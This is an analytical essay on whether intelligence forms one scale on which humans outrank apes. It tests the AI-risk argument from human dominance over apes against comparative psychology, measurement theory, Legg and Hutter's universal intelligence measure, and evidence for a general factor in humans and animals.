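# Whether intelligence is a single scale on which humans outrank apes

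## The claim that humans outrank apes, and the argument that uses it

Many people think of intelligence as a single quantity that ranks all minds, with humans at the top and the other apes some way below. This is the single-scale view. The idea is old, and biologists have long objected to it. People writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it when they take the gap between humans and other apes as a guide to what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people.

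Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could endanger humanity, drew a well-known version of the scale. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay of May 2008 on the site Read the Sequences, he describes the graphs he used in lectures. One, which he calls parochial, is a horizontal line from "village idiot" to Einstein, the range of minds that people meet in everyday life. On the line he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, and the line continues to the right with no animal on it. He expects machines could occupy that empty stretch. He fills it with minds from science fiction, such as a "Jupiter Brain", a planet-sized computer, but concedes that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

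At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to this diagram, saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The right spacing depends on what the line measures, which for Yudkowsky is distance "in the space of brain designs". Einstein's brain had the same main parts as the village idiot's, including a cerebellum, a hippocampus and a prefrontal cortex, and perhaps only minor genetic differences separate the two people. The "brain-design-distance" from either of them to a chimpanzee is far larger.

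The distance between two brain designs is a measure of how differently the brains are built, while a test score is a measure of what an animal does on some task. A small change in design might make a large difference in ability. On a scale of contributions to physics, the village idiot would be next to the chimpanzee and Einstein would be far away, much as Hofstadter wanted. Distance also has no direction. An octopus brain differs from a human brain far more than a chimpanzee's does, but that alone does not show which of the three animals is the most intelligent. The list of shared brain parts also gives little support to Yudkowsky's spacing, since a chimpanzee has all three of them too. His diagram may still be roughly right, but the order of its points needs a basis other than brain design.

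### The argument in steps

The 2008 essay discusses how far a machine could surpass humans, but not whether it would dominate them. The comparison with apes adds the idea of domination. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, says that humans are rather like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and that humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees, in a way that chimpanzees do not. The post cites a 2017 reply in which Yudkowsky used the analogy against François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted that machine intelligence could grow explosively. The expectation that greater intelligence will bring such power has spread well beyond specialists. Flam (2025), in the newspaper column *AI Thinks It's Smart. Chimps May Beg to Differ*, notes that many people claim AI systems that surpass humans in intelligence will quickly enslave them, destroy them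 or solve all their problems.

Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. One scale ranks all minds from less to more intelligent.
2. Humans rank above apes on that scale.
3. Humans dominate apes because they rank above them.
4. An AI could rank above humans.

The conclusion is that an AI could dominate humans. Dominance here means that one group can decide another's fate and the other group cannot reverse the decision. For example, people's decisions will largely determine whether wild chimpanzees have any forest left in a hundred years, and the chimpanzees cannot overturn those decisions.

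Yudkowsky's diagram supplies every premise except premise 3, which the conclusion depends on most. Premise 3 is a causal claim based on a single case, and the conclusion needs it to hold more generally, so that a higher-ranking mind would tend to dominate a lower-ranking one whatever the two were made of. But humans differ from apes in many ways, including language, group size and the accumulated techniques that each generation passes to the next. If one of these differences explains human dominance, rank on a scale of intelligence might have had little to do with it, or might have mattered only by making that difference possible.

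Premises 1 to 3 are about animals that exist, so experiments and the historical record can test them. Most of what follows examines that evidence. If the premises turn out weaker than they look, the remaining question is how much of the conclusion they still support. Some critics reject premise 1 outright. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence has a single dimension, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, defends a model on which general intelligence "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity".

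People who believe the conclusion have an answer to this. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of two siblings. If each is better at one thing, comparing them may mean little. If one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it would be silly to insist that they are level. On this view, it is enough that AI systems keep getting better at an ever-wider range of skills, and nobody has to say exactly how intelligent ChatGPT, a human and a fruit fly are. The reply is sensible, but it gives up most of premise 1. It also leaves premise 3 in need of repair, because without a single scale, its defenders have to explain which of the many skills gave humans their power over apes.

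### From the great chain of being to the learning laboratory

The idea that living things can be ranked is much older than the science of animal minds. In his *History of Animals*, Aristotle placed animals above plants because they move and sense. He also placed animals that bear live young above those that lay eggs, and animals with blood above those without. Medieval writers extended the ranking into the great chain of being, or *scala naturae* ("ladder of nature"), which ran from stones through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. Marino (2003), in *Has Scala Naturae Thinking Come Between Neuropsychology and Comparative Neuroscience?*, describes it as a series of fixed levels of increasing perfection. A higher place on the chain therefore meant greater worth as well as greater ability.

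Naturalists were still adding to the scale well into the eighteenth century. *The first use of a taxonomic tree* (2009), a blog post on the history of classification, reproduces an account of the scale that the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet drew up in 1745. Humans, who have reason, come first, followed by the "half-reasoning elephant" and then by birds, fishes and insects, which Bonnet thought acted on instinct alone. To close the gaps, he made the ostrich and the bat links between birds and mammals. In this account, the animal just below humans is an elephant, not an ape. Bonnet had no measurements to go on, and someone with a higher opinion of apes could have ranked the animals differently.

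Darwin's theory of evolution replaced the chain with branching descent, but the ladder lasted longer in the study of minds than in the study of bodies. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, point out that Darwin himself described animal minds by their similarity to the human mind, writing, for example, that the two differ in degree and not in kind. George Romanes, a younger colleague of Darwin's and a founder of comparative psychology (the study of behaviour and mental processes across species), held that the "lower down" one goes in the animal kingdom, the more reflex prevails over voluntary action and the less an animal can adjust to changed conditions (quoted in Barton and Barrett, 2025, *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*). As late as 1958, the American psychologist Harry Harlow proposed that learning problems might be ranked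 by difficulty, and that animals' success on them would roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale", the modern name for the ladder.

By the 1960s psychologists were running experiments that seemed to support this. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, reviews the best known of them, in which M. E. Bitterman and colleagues tested goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In serial reversal learning, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches the food between them. Rats almost always get quicker with each new switch. Bitterman reported that goldfish never do, though he later withdrew that finding. In probability learning, both options are rewarded, but one more often than the other. Bitterman classed each species' performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". When the options differed in position,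 monkeys, rats, pigeons and turtles were all ratlike. When they differed in appearance, turtles were fishlike in both tasks and pigeons only in probability learning. He concluded that new ways of solving problems appear in spatial tasks before visual ones "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

### Hodos and Campbell's objection

In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in a paper on why comparative psychology had no theory. They started from the fact that the history of life forms a tree, because new species arise when one population splits into two that go on changing separately. Every living species is at the tip of a branch, and the ancestors it shares with other species are at the forks below. A goldfish is therefore not an early version of a rat, nor a rat an early version of a monkey, because their lines split long ago and all of them have been evolving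 ever since. Humans and chimpanzees likewise descend from a common ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago, rather than one from the other, and both lines have had the same amount of time to change. Hodos and Campbell, as quoted by Marino, call primates "only one of the many lines of vertebrates" that survive today.

If that is right, living animals don't form a scale, and none is a lower stage of another. An experimenter who compares a goldfish, a turtle, a pigeon, a rat and a monkey is comparing the ends of five branches and can't treat them as five steps in the growth of intelligence. Such contrasts, Hodos and Campbell wrote, "do not permit generalizations to be made about the evolution of intelligence", because the animals do not represent a common line of descent. Dewey (2007), in an introductory psychology textbook, points out that putting rat, cat, monkey and human in a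 row has an odd implication. It suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, and that a smart monkey would think like a dull human. Yudkowsky's line can be read the same way, with the village idiot coming next after a very clever chimpanzee.

Macphail thought the criticism justified, but he also thought that animals on a tree of descent could still be ranked by a measured trait, and he seems right about that. Zoologists can rank living mammals by top running speed without supposing that the slow ones are at an earlier stage of evolving into fast ones. Macphail argued that if one species can solve a wider range of problems than another, it is reasonable to call it more intelligent, even though the two may have reached their abilities by quite different routes. Hodos and Campbell's objection removes the order that people had assumed before any testing, but Premise 1 survives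 as a hypothesis that needs support from measurements.

Some psychologists tried to keep more of the ladder by sorting animals into grades, which are levels of evolutionary advance that unrelated lines could reach independently. They called the upward movement anagenesis. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defends this approach and says a grade could be defined by brain size relative to body size, by how flexible an animal's behaviour is, or by the most advanced kind of learning it can manage. He would divide the primates into three levels, with those that use no language at the bottom, apes that have learned some language above them, and humans at the top. But he grants that the choice of criteria is partly subjective and that "many orderly arrangements are possible". This is a large concession for the single-scale view, because the ranking then depends on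 which criterion someone picks, and anyone who picks language has put humans first before looking at any other ability.

Experimental results fit the ladder less neatly than people expected. After reviewing the learning experiments, Macphail concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates, and he attributed human superiority to a capacity for language that only humans have. His conclusion would put the mouse and the chimpanzee at the same point on Yudkowsky's line. Few researchers now go that far. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a 2018 review of dog cognition, rejects Macphail's conclusion. It also notes a recent revival of attempts to rank all species by intelligence, but does not join it. It argues that species' minds do differ, and that the differences make sense only in light of each animal's ancestry and way of life.

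### Separate abilities

If the ladder cannot rank species, the natural alternative is to compare their abilities one at a time. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Lockard went further and claimed that what his colleagues called intelligence was really "an aggregate of special abilities", each evolved to meet a particular problem in an animal's surroundings. Bitterman scornfully attributed such views to "a few half-digested findings". Macphail was more patient and treated the matter as a question of fact. Two species may live in very different places and still solve some of their problems by the same means.

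Comparisons of humans with apes often cover three groups of abilities. Working memory is the capacity to hold and use information over seconds while doing a task, for example to remember which cups in a row one has already searched. Physical cognition is reasoning about objects, space, quantity and cause. An ape uses it to judge which of two sticks is long enough to reach a piece of fruit, or which of two dishes holds more. Social cognition covers learning from others, communicating with them and inferring their goals and knowledge. A child uses it to follow a pointing finger to a hidden toy or to copy how an adult opens a box. An animal could do well in one group and badly in another, which a single rank would hide.

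The list itself is biased toward human abilities. Barton and Barrett observe that comparative psychologists took working memory, planning, causal reasoning and similar abilities from the study of the human mind, so the "higher" abilities are always ones that humans are known to have. Biologists do not write about higher locomotion or sophisticated metabolism. Researchers have called crows "feathered apes", but nobody judges humans by how closely they resemble crows. Human success over apes on abilities chosen this way is therefore weaker evidence for premise 2 than it first appears, and a task from the same list on which an ape does better deserves more attention.

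## What it means to rank minds on one scale

When people compare minds ability by ability, they often find one ahead on some abilities and behind on others. They may still call one of the two smarter, and they could mean any of four things by it:

1. It is superior on every dimension: at least as good on every ability compared, and better on at least one.
2. It has a higher composite score, the total that someone gets by weighting its scores on several abilities and adding them up.
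3. It stands higher on a general factor, or g, a statistical quantity that accounts for the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together.
4. It can reach more goals in more environments.

Writers who argue from apes to AI seldom say whether ranking higher means being superior on every dimension, having a higher composite score, or reaching more goals. The choice affects premise 2, that humans rank above apes. If chimpanzees did better than people on even one task, humans would not rank higher in the first sense, but they still could in the other two.

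### Three invented minds

Suppose three minds have these scores out of ten on working memory, physical cognition and social cognition. The last two columns give composite scores, first with equal weights and then with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Mind | Working memory | Physical cognition | Social cognition | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 | 6.4 |
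| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 | 5.7 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7.67 | 8.2 |

With equal weights, B ranks ahead of A because its four-point lead in physical cognition outweighs A's three-point lead in working memory. With the other weights, A ranks ahead, although neither mind has changed. Social cognition doesn't affect the ranking because A and B score the same on it. A leads whenever working memory has more than four-thirds the weight of physical cognition, and B leads when it has less.

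C is better than both on all three abilities, so its total is higher under any weighting that has no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

An ordering is complete if, for any two things, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Composite scores give a complete ordering because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Ranking one mind above another only when it is superior on every dimension gives a partial ordering, in which C is above both A and B, but A and B are unranked. A and B are not tied, because if they were, a small improvement in A's working memory would put A ahead. Raising that score from 9 to 9.5 still leaves A behind on physical cognition, so the pair remains unranked. Premise 1 requires a complete ordering, since it places all minds on one scale. Having many dimensions therefore removes some rankings, such as that of A and B, but keeps others,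 such as C above A.

Counting the abilities on which each mind is ahead, without weighting them, can fail to produce a ranking. Yudkowsky and Soares count this way when they compare two siblings, one better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. But suppose three minds score (3,1,2), (2,3,1) and (1,2,3) on three abilities. The first beats the second on two abilities, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two, so the results form a circle and no mind ranks first. A circle of three minds cannot arise if every lead is wider than two to one, as the siblings' lead is.

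### What kind of numbers the scores are

The table treats a 9 in working memory as a quantity we can multiply and add. Whether that makes sense depends on the type of scale. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) distinguishes three common types. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, differences are also meaningful, but the unit and zero point are arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a real zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

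If the working-memory scores are only ordinal, someone could replace 6, 9 and 10 with 6, 7 and 10 and lose no information. Under the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, A's total would drop to 5.4, putting B ahead. On interval scales, the choice of unit acts as a hidden weight. For example, doubling all the physical-cognition scores with the same weights gives A 6.8 and B 6.9, so B is again ahead. On ratio scales, one can multiply the scores instead of adding them, using the weights as exponents, so that the choice of unit does not affect the ranking. B is still ahead, by about 5.7 to 5.6.

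None of these changes affects C, which ranks first on every ability however the scores are renumbered, as long as their order stays the same. Superiority on every dimension therefore requires only ordinal information. Yudkowsky's line requires at least an interval scale, because his point depends on the distances between the mouse, the chimpanzee and Einstein. Calling a machine twice as intelligent as a person requires a ratio scale.

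Results from the theory of voting show how hard it is to do without such information. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply them to words like "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", treating each dimension as if it were a voter who ranks the candidates. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that, in this setting, covers dimensions that are merely ordinal and that no one can compare with each other. Suppose that a rule for combining them must give a complete and consistent ranking of three or more minds, and must also meet four conditions:

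- it works for any set of scores
- it puts one mind above another that is worse on every ability
- it ranks two minds using only the scores of those two
- it never lets a single ability settle every comparison

No rule can do all of this. To avoid the problem, D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer either to allow incomplete or inconsistent rankings or to assume that the dimensions carry more than ordinal information. The richer information makes weighted sums possible, but it does not determine the correct weights.

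Different abilities may also be measured on different types of scale. The number of digits a person can hold in mind has a true zero, while skill at reading other people's intentions might be only ordinal. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no method of combining scales of different types satisfies a set of plausible conditions. Hedden and Nebel think her theorem rests on too strict a view of measurement and does not rule out overall comparisons. They don't offer their own method, and they doubt that one method would suit every concept.

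A general factor's weights come from data. Researchers give many tests to many individuals, and a test gets more weight if its scores correlate strongly with scores on the others. Researchers still choose the tests and the population, but they don't have to decide how much weight to give an ability such as working memory. The weights may not apply to other kinds of mind. Among humans, a high IQ score may indicate wider ability. But a computer could get a respectable score with separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else, as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*.

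### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a scale that would fit any agent at all, human, animal or machine. They defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

An agent π is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

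V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros, for example, has low complexity because a short program can print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted total of its expected rewards across all environments in E.

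Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason in the simpler way to score better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure. The weights also have the odd consequence that a chimpanzee's skill at living in a rainforest would add almost nothing to its score, because a program that describes a rainforest would be extremely long.

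The formula gives sensible results for simple machines. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic learning program, which records what followed each action and usually repeats whatever worked best, scores higher. Programs that remember more or plan further ahead score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run, scores highest. It always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, given the weights in the formula.

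Legg and Hutter were unsure whether a person would score all that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Nobody can calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The measure puts every agent on a single scale, as premise 1 requires, but it has not produced a ranking of humans and apes.

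### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on the language. Legg and Hutter therefore had to pick a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. They pointed out that changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a translator for the other. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024.

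Suppose that on one machine a memory puzzle takes 10 bits and a planning puzzle takes 12. The memory puzzle then has four times the weight. On another machine the lengths could be reversed, and an agent with a good memory might swap ranks with an agent that plans well, as A and B did. Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings could change this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

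Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take the AIXI agent built for one reference machine and describe an environment where its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A second reference machine can have such a short program for this environment that the environment gets nearly all the weight. Measured with the second machine, that AIXI agent scores close to zero, and an agent that starts with a different action scores close to one. A similar method can bring any computable policy, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

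Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but no one had found a principled way to pick a natural one. They consider admitting only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but somebody would then have to choose the standard. Their result shows that the formula alone does not fix a ranking. Legg and Hutter's scale is therefore a composite score, and choosing a reference machine implicitly chooses the weights. The result does not show that rankings of ordinary agents vary much between ordinary reference machines.

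Leike and Hutter also prove that, across all computable environments, no agent is superior to any other on every dimension. If two agents ever respond differently to the same history, one can construct an environment that repeats that history and then gives full reward forever to either agent and nothing to the other. Even AIXI is therefore not superior in this sense to an agent that does nothing. C beat A and B on a list of three abilities, but if the list included every imaginable task, neither C nor any other mind would beat another on all of them.

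### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly objects to the single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay in The Technium against predictions of an AI takeover. He describes intelligence as a combination of many types of cognition, each with its own range. He argues that if it were a single dimension, people should be able to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent, but that there is no scientific evidence for any such order. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". A commentator in The New Atlantis agrees, and says it is not really meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is more intelligent, because all three are equally well adapted to their ways of life.

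Kelly's eight animals are a fair challenge to the idea of a complete ordering, but his conclusion goes too far, as C's lead over A and B shows. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the point with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and several other skills, and every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, so we can tell who is the better player without weighting the skills. A reader reasonably objects in a comment that people know what skills a center fielder needs but have no such agreed list for intelligence. That makes it harder to establish that one mind is superior on every dimension, but the claim is still meaningful.

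Kelly relies on that meaning himself. He predicts that AI systems will exceed humans in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if people understand what it would mean for a machine to surpass humans.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and that it comes in degrees. But they deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. A researcher would have to sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight each type, score the system on each and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for being very bad at something important. If this "Model X" gives a system a score of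 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. In their view, choosing tasks that humans care about would be no less arbitrary, since humans too can function in only a few of the possible environments and would fail in the deep sea or the Earth's crust.

This seems right about the number, and A and B are a small example. But the order need not be arbitrary too. Two models may score C at 7.67 and 8.2, or at 3.56 and 900, and still both rank C ahead of A. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for some such agreement when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also quote two well-known definitions of superintelligence that need no overall score. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".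 In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom required a superintelligence to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Premise 4 could therefore be true of an AI even if premise 1 is false.

Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and whether a mind with such exceptions is still smarter overall depends on how far reasonable weightings agree. For example, a mind D might score (9,9,4), compared with B's (6,6,5). B is one point better at social cognition, but it has the higher total only if social cognition gets more than three-quarters of the weight, which few people would think reasonable for a measure of general intelligence. D'Ambrosio and Hedden propose that a comparison is determinately true if it holds on every way of combining the dimensions that the context allows, and neither determinately true nor determinately false if those ways disagree. If no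 allowed weighting gives social cognition that much weight, D is determinately smarter than B. Whether A is smarter than B is vague, in the way that it can be vague whether a man is bald. Such vagueness is much less damaging than meaninglessness, since some people are clearly bald even though there are borderline cases.

People can still disagree about which weightings to allow. Someone who believes that humans owe their success mainly to learning from one another might give social cognition four-fifths of the weight, which would put B ahead of D. How often such disagreements matter depends on whether minds that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If abilities are closely correlated, most pairs of minds will look like C and A, and almost any weighting will rank them the same way. If strength in one ability often comes with weakness in another, many pairs will look like A and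 B. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the second pattern across species and between AI systems and humans.

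## Evidence for a general factor within and across species

People who are strong in one mental ability are usually strong in others. Those who are good at verbal reasoning, for example, are on average better than most at remembering digits, reacting quickly and recognising shapes. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, noticed this pattern early in the twentieth century and attributed it to a general factor, g. If the abilities of species also rise and fall together, the choice of weights will matter little to the single-scale view. Researchers have looked for the pattern both among members of one species and among the averages of many species.

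### Extracting a factor from test scores

*Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank* reports the correlations in the table, which are between four short tests that UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave to its volunteers. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together in an exact straight-line relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Lower scores are better on two of the tests, so the table reverses their signs so that a positive correlation always means that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other.

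| | Number memory | Reasoning | Reaction speed | Visual memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number memory | 1 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Reasoning | 0.39 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Reaction speed | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Visual memory | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Correlation with first component | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Psychologists call a table like this, in which every correlation is positive, a positive manifold. To extract a factor, a statistician rescales the four tests so that each has a variance of 1, then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. The last row shows each test's correlation with this component. The squares of those correlations add up to 1.60, so the component accounts for 40% of the total variance of 4. Reasoning gets the most weight because it has the strongest correlations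 with the other tests. Factor analysis, a closely related method, also sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of the evidence on animals, reports that g in humans also usually explains about 40% of the variance. A 40% share from four tests is less impressive than it sounds, because any one component would account for 25% even if the tests were uncorrelated. When the Biobank analysts left out number memory, the first component's share rose to 44%, although the three remaining tests correlate more weakly with one another, because three uncorrelated tests would already give 33%. A percentage based on only a few tests is therefore weak evidence by itself, and researchers can seldom give animals more than a few.

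There is much more evidence for g in humans. The psychologist John Carroll examined over 460 sets of test data in 1993, and his results persuaded most of his colleagues that g exists. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample of people takes two different and varied sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly and rank individuals in much the same order. The factor also predicts school results, job performance and health better than separate abilities do. The choice of tests and weights therefore matters less among humans than the invented minds A and B might suggest. Some pairs of people will still resemble A and B, because g accounts for less than half of the variance.

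Nobody knows why the tests correlate. Every test might draw on one underlying capacity, as Spearman thought. Or mental processes might start out independent in early life and then help one another develop, as in a model that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006. For example, a child with a good memory picks up words faster, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason. A third possibility is that each test uses several processes and any two tests share some of them, which would make the scores correlate even if the processes are unrelated. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, raises this possibility for animals, whose success on quite different tasks might depend on associative learning, such as linking a cue with a reward.

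Under any of these explanations, g can rank the people who took the tests, but they lead to different expectations about other species. If abilities correlate because they reinforce each other during a long childhood, the abilities of an animal that grows up in a few months might correlate only weakly.

### Individuals and species

Even a perfect general factor within each of two species would not show that one species ranks above the other. Suppose three animals of one species score (4,6), (5,7) and (6,8) on memory and social skill, and three of a second species score (6,4), (7,5) and (8,6). The two abilities correlate perfectly within each species. But the species averages are (5,7) and (7,5), so the first species is better at social tasks, the second is better at memory, and their totals are equal. Across all six animals the correlation is slightly negative, at −0.2. Species averages can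 also correlate strongly across abilities even when those abilities vary independently within each species. Burkart and colleagues therefore write g for a factor among individuals and G for a factor among species, and want separate evidence that each reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour.

Factor analysis also works only on differences between individuals. If every member of a species has some ability to the same degree, that ability does not contribute to the species' g. Almost all human adults can use a language, which may be the largest mental difference between them and chimpanzees, but human g can only reflect how people differ in using it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that g describes a population rather than a single agent, and that ability scores estimated from one population are not properly comparable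 with those from another, even on the same tests.

### Mice, birds and chimpanzees

The best evidence for g outside humans comes from mice. In the studies that Burkart and colleagues review, mice learn what to fear, tell odours apart and find their way through mazes, and a first component usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in their performance. Mice that score high on this component are also better at ignoring distractions and at working out the answer by exclusion. Training a mouse's working memory raises its score. A team led by Louis Matzel took 21 further measurements of 43 mice and found that fear, general activity and physical differences did not explain the component.

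The results for chimpanzees conflict. In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 physical and social tasks. The chimpanzees' scores gave two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks. The children's scores gave three, with physical and social tasks on separate factors. Neither species showed a single general factor. Because such a factor is well established in humans, its absence among the children suggests that the tasks or the analysis could have missed it in the chimpanzees too. Scores on some tasks also hardly varied, which leaves little for any factor to explain.

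Hopkins and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable*, gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from the same battery and did find a general factor (g). Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it, and the results held when 86 of the animals were retested two years later. But the factor was apparent only without "rotation", a common statistical step that spreads the explained variance over several components so that each closely matches a few tests. Most specialists recommend against rotation when looking for g, because it tends to break up a general factor. A later comparison, *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, used nine tasks of self-control, working memory and flexible attention. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive among 185 children but not among 55 chimpanzees, a sample too small to give stable estimates.

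In the meta-analysis *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue that compressing many scores into one can mislead researchers who do it incorrectly. They recommend mixed models, which estimate the correlations between abilities directly. Using these models to reanalyse data on related animals, they found genetic links that a single factor would have hidden. A first component can also be misleading. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports that in pheasants it accounted for 35% of the variation in four abilities, about as much as in mice. But the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.24, and birds with high scores on the other abilities tended to be worse at telling visual patterns apart. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), however, report a pattern closer to the human one in *Evidence for a general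 cognitive structure in pigeons*. Chimpanzees probably have a general factor as well, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for mice.

### Comparing species

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, set out to test whether some primates do better than others whatever the task. They gathered experiments published up to early 2001 in which different kinds of non-human primate had faced the same problem. This gave them 30 procedures of nine types, such as using tools, moving food around obstacles and remembering where someone had hidden a reward. In each procedure they ranked the genera, which are groups of closely related species such as the macaques. They had 24 genera in all, and explained the rankings with a simple model:

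performance of a genus in a procedure = θ + η + ε

Here θ is the general ability of the genus, the same in every procedure. The second term, η, is its special strength or weakness at that type of task, and ε is error. No genus had an η that differed reliably from zero, whereas η would be large if primate minds were mainly collections of special skills. With θ alone, the model ordered 194 of 229 pairs of genera correctly (84.7%), and adding η did not improve on this. The great apes ranked above the gibbons, the monkeys and the prosimians (lemurs and their relatives).

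This result supports the single-scale view more directly than any other, but it has limits. The 84.7% measures how well the model fits the rankings used to build it, so the model would probably do worse on new experiments. Deaner and colleagues used no social tasks, and they left out procedures in which the animals had not clearly differed. Many samples were tiny. In one memory experiment from 1932, each genus of great ape tested was represented by a single animal: an orangutan, a chimpanzee and a gorilla. The order also had exceptions. For example, macaques beat all three genera of great apes at one kind of learning. Deaner and colleagues call the ranking of animals on a one-dimensional scale "flawed". They claim that one group can have better general abilities than another while lacking some of the other's special abilities.

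Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compiled reports of 62 primate species, in captivity and in the wild, inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation. Species that scored high on it also tended to score high on Deaner and colleagues' θ and in laboratory studies of learning. This agreement is impressive because the problems with counting reports, such as the extra attention that popular species receive, differ from the problems with small laboratory samples. The reports also covered social behaviours, which Deaner and colleagues' data did not.

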